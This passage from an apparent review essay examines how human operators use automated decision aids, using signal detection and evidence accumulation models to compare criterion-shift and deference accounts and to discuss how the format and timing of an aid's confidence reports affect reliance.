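The last two screeners have the same c, but the one who defers accepts correct advice less often and wrong advice more often. This screener follows the aid on deferred bags even when the image clearly contradicts it, and ignores the aid on the other bags even when the image is ambiguous.

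The deferral and criterion-shift accounts differ only if deferral is unrelated to the operator's own evidence. A screener who follows the aid on all ambiguous images and no others makes the same decisions as one who moves the criterion. Good use of an aid therefore depends on operators recognising when their own evidence is weak.

In the table, random deference lowers d′ within each of the aid's verdicts and a steady shift in criterion does not. An unsteady criterion also lowers d′, so a drop in d′ is not enough to identify random deference. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, asked 319 people which of two squares contained more dots. In some conditions, a message said that one side was three times more likely to be correct, or that both sides were equally likely.

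People leaned towards the more likely side, and their d′ was lower than after the neutral message, by about 0.3 when the message came before the dots and 0.2 when it came after. To answer against the message, people must judge whether the evidence is strong enough as well as which side it favours. Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop in d′ to trial-to-trial variation in how strong people require the evidence to be.

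Such noise could cancel much of an aid's benefit. In the earlier example with an 80% reliable aid, a fall in the screener's d′ from 1.5 to 1.2 would reduce correct decisions from 85% to 82%, even if the average criterion stayed the same. However, people who sometimes ignored the message would also show a lower d′, and Zheng and colleagues mention inattention as a possible source of the noise. A lower d′ after advice is therefore evidence against a steady criterion, but it doesn't establish deference.

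### Tests with psychometric functions

A psychometric function provides a better test because it shows how often a person gives a particular answer at each stimulus strength. For a baggage screener, it could plot how often they answer "threat" after the aid has said "threat", for bags that range from clearly harmless to clearly dangerous. If the screener shifts their criterion, the curve moves sideways, so ambiguous bags receive more "threat" answers but clearly harmless ones still receive almost none. If the screener defers to the aid at random, the bottom of the curve rises, because they sometimes adopt the aid's answer even when the bag looks clearly harmless.

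For a bag whose evidence averages three standard deviations below neutral, the screener in the table who moves the criterion would answer "threat" less than 1% of the time, while the screener who defers would answer "threat" 40% of the time. Lapses of attention can also raise the bottom of the curve, but experimenters can estimate them from unaided trials, where they also occur.

The colour task could not provide such curves because its images hardly varied in strength. Each image had 65,536 pixels, so the share of orange in an orange-dominant image rarely strayed more than 0.4 percentage points from 52%. This may be partly why Bartlett and McCarley found that the two accounts fitted their 2017 data almost equally well.

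McCarley's group later tested 130 people on a task in which they averaged sets of numbers to choose between two answers, with and without a 93% reliable aid. The deference model fitted better, and the estimated share of trials on which a person deferred to the aid ranged from 2% to 95%. The screener in the table would make 78% of decisions correctly at the lowest of these rates and 92% at the highest. An average deferral rate would describe few of the people in such a group.

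That range also makes deference a more plausible explanation for the 2017 colour data. The number-averaging result suggests that deferral rates can vary that widely between people, which Bartlett and McCarley had doubted.

The group's experiments in *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* added a third possibility, a mixture model in which people choose at random between the criterion and deference strategies on each trial. Participants classified numerical readings as signal or noise with help from a binary aid. The task was harder for some groups of participants because their readings varied more. Varying the difficulty was useful because the best shift in criterion is larger for people with a lower d′. The mixture model fitted better than either the criterion or the deference model.

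The mixture can reproduce either simpler model, so its advantage depends partly on how heavily the comparison penalises extra flexibility. The result supports the idea that neither simple strategy is sufficient more strongly than the idea that people choose between them at random. It also applies to verdicts given without confidence, and a graded report could change the mixture by giving people a reason to defer on some trials rather than others.

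### The operator's own confidence

People may use aids poorly because they compare their trust in the aid with their confidence in themselves and rely on whichever is greater. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested this with 80 students who judged from the length of bars whether a product was faulty. Working alone, the students had a d′ of 1.79, or about 81% correct. Half then used an aid that was right 90% of the time, and half used one that was right 70% of the time. Within each half, some students learned after every decision whether they had been right, while others received no feedback.

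These results also help distinguish the two accounts. The next table shows the d′ that each account predicts from the average shift in c towards the aid's verdict. Here d′ is scored by whether the product was really faulty. The ideal shifts were about 1.23 with the better aid and 0.47 with the worse one.

| Aid and feedback | Shift in c | d′ predicted by a steady criterion | d′ predicted by random deference | Actual d′ |
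|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% reliable, feedback | 1.15 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 90% reliable, no feedback | 0.70 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 70% reliable, feedback | 0.55 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 70% reliable, no feedback | 0.35 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Random deference comes closer in every row. With the 70% reliable aid, students did significantly worse than they had alone. Random deference can explain this because it replaces some of the students' own answers with those of a less accurate aid. A criterion shift that is in the right direction but too small cannot, because any such shift is still better than ignoring the aid. However, the calculation uses group averages. Students would also have lost sensitivity if they examined the bars less carefully once they had an aid.

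Feedback helped only with the better aid, where it raised d′ from 2.0 to 2.5. Even then, students did no better than if they had copied the aid.

Students' confidence in their own decisions was not significantly correlated with following the aid or with d′. They rated this confidence at 3.5 out of 5 and their trust in the better aid at 3.4, although that aid was much more accurate than they were. Trust after training predicted how readily students accepted the aid's "pass" verdicts (r = 0.31) and how well they performed (r = 0.32), but not how readily they accepted its "sort out" verdicts.

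The correlations with trust are weak evidence about differences between people because they appear to pool data from both aids, and the better aid increased trust, acceptance and d′ together. The result for confidence is also limited, because students rated their confidence only once per block. To combine evidence well, an operator needs to know how sure they are on each trial. In the reasoning task described earlier, people did keep their first answer more often when they were confident in it.

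Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people instead treat the aid as a teammate, so they feel they should accept some of its advice and contribute something themselves. The experiment did not measure this attitude. If they are right, this would explain why people defer to the aid on trials where the evidence gives them no reason to.

Displaying the aid's confidence may also make an operator's own confidence less useful. Research published in 2025 found that people's confidence in their own judgements moves towards the confidence that an AI displays. Suppose a screener is 70% sure that a bag is clear and the aid is 80% sure that it holds a threat. Together, these imply a 63% chance of a threat. If seeing the aid's figure raises the screener's confidence in "clear" to 80%, the two judgements cancel out and the screener has no reason to follow the aid, even though it is the more reliable source.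 Asking for the screener's answer and confidence before showing the aid's might prevent this.

### Advice as evidence that builds up over time

Signal detection theory treats a decision as a single comparison of evidence with a criterion. Evidence accumulation models also explain how long the decision takes. *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, 2021) applies one of these models to air traffic control. In this model, evidence for "conflict" and "no conflict" builds up in two separate counters. Each counter has a starting point, a rate and a threshold, and the first to reach its threshold determines the answer.

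Advice could change the rates in two ways. It could speed up the counter for the recommended answer, which the researchers call excitation, or slow down the counter for the other answer, which they call inhibition. Strong excitation could produce an answer before the operator had taken in anything about the aircraft. With inhibition alone, the counter for the recommended answer still needs evidence from the aircraft to reach its threshold.

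The researchers tested 24 people, who each made 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would pass too close together. On half the trials, an aid that was right 90% of the time displayed its verdict next to the aircraft. The comparison below uses trials with matched aircraft and no aid.

| Aid's verdict | Accuracy with the aid | Accuracy without it | Time for a correct answer with the aid | Time without it |
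|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 94% | 89% | 2.08 s | 2.03 s |
| Wrong | 73% | 89% | 2.48 s | 2.02 s |

Correct advice made people more accurate but no faster, while wrong advice slowed people even when they correctly rejected it. This pattern fits inhibition, and the fitted model showed strong inhibition and only weak excitation. The aid had little effect on thresholds, and Strickland and colleagues found no support for a version of the model in which thresholds changed with the aid's advice.

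The response times are evidence against pure deference in this task. If people deferred to the aid on some trials and ignored it on the rest, they could correctly overrule it only when ignoring it, so those correct answers should take about as long as correct answers without an aid. They took nearly half a second longer, which suggests that people weighed the advice against what they saw.

The scoring may have encouraged this caution. Participants lost nine points for accepting wrong advice and one for rejecting right advice. They did not know these weights, but the experimenters told them that accepting wrong advice carried a substantially larger penalty. Under this scoring, the best c for someone who is right 89% of the time alone would be only about −0.24. The average accuracies imply a c of about −0.47, so people leaned towards the advice about twice as far as was optimal. If both errors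 had carried the same penalty, the best c would have been about −0.90, and the same behaviour would have looked like underuse of the aid.

People who gained more from right advice also lost more from wrong advice (r = 0.79). Both the criterion and deference accounts predict this, since people who follow an aid more often also follow more of its mistakes. The two effects were partly separate in the fitted model, where people with stronger inhibition gained more accuracy from the aid and people with stronger excitation lost more when it was wrong.

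*Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2022) used a similar task in a later experiment to compare aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time. People treated the less reliable aid mainly as an advisor, but they counted the more reliable aid's advice directly as evidence for an answer. People who trusted the aid more also relied more on its advice as direct evidence. A graded report might cause the same change from one trial to the next, with "75% sure" holding back the opposing answer and "95% sure" nearly deciding the response. This is a guess, because the experiment varied only overall reliability and the aids gave no confidence for individual cases.

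The effect of timing also has to be inferred, since these experiments did not vary when the advice appeared. A confidence report that arrived before the stimulus could raise the starting point for the recommended answer, and a more confident report would raise it further. If the report appeared with the stimulus, the operator would read it while evidence was already building up, so it would mainly change the rates of accumulation. A higher starting point matters most when people answer quickly, while a change in rate still matters when they take longer, so an early report should bias fast answers most and a concurrent report should bias slow answers too.

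The dot experiment gives some reason to doubt such a neat division. Researchers usually model early cues as changes in starting point or rate. A cue that appears after the stimulus comes too late to change either, yet Zheng and colleagues found that early and late messages had similar effects. They suggest that early cues may also act late in the decision, when people settle on an answer.

### What the accounts predict for format and timing

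If operators respond to the report by shifting their decision criterion, the format matters mainly because it changes the probability they infer from it. A clear format should bring the criterion (c) closer to its ideal value at each confidence level without changing sensitivity (d′) within a level. Exact percentages would allow finer adjustments than words, but these could also add noise.

If people defer to the aid, a format helps by changing how often or on which trials they defer. The screener with a d′ of 1.5 is right on 77% of bags alone. If the aid's confidence is 90% on half the bags and 60% on the rest, deferring on a random half of the bags gives 76% correct. Deferring only when the aid's confidence is 90% gives 84%, and an ideal user would reach 85%. Showing the two confidence levels as easily distinguished words would therefore work nearly as well as showing exact figures, provided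 people used the words to choose when to defer.

The vehicle experiment allows a rough test of these predictions. If random deference had caused the whole shift in c between the two confidence labels, d′ should have been about 0.29 lower on "highly confident" missions. It was 0.07 lower, with a margin of error that excludes a drop of 0.29. This favours a moving criterion over random deference, in contrast to the number-averaging and product-inspection results. Having all the figures on the screen may have helped students weigh the advice on every mission.

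The format experiments rarely test which strategy people use. In the colour task, performance was similar across formats, which could have happened because participants' criterion remained too cautious in every format or because they ignored the displayed confidence when deciding whether to defer. The skin cancer study came closer to a test, finding that switching followed the AI's confidence only with the frequency display. This would be expected if a format helps people choose when to defer, but that display also differed from the others in content.

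People who use the report to move their criterion should move it less after an early report if they forget or discount that report while looking at the image. Zheng and colleagues tested this with many more people than Bang and Rahnev, though with messages about probability rather than an aid. The late message again produced the larger shift in the criterion, c, but the difference was 0.14 (95% interval −0.01 to 0.29), compared with 0.36 in Bang and Rahnev's experiment. The advantage of late information is probably smaller than the earlier result suggested.

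An early report lets people who defer skip examining the image. Early reports should therefore produce more quick answers and shorter searches than late reports, which arrive after people have already examined the image. In the knife-search task, McCarley's group varied when a binary aid's output appeared and found similar performance across experiments, closest to that of someone who defers half the time. These results give no sign that timing changes deferral much, but the aid didn't report its confidence, which could have helped people choose when to defer.
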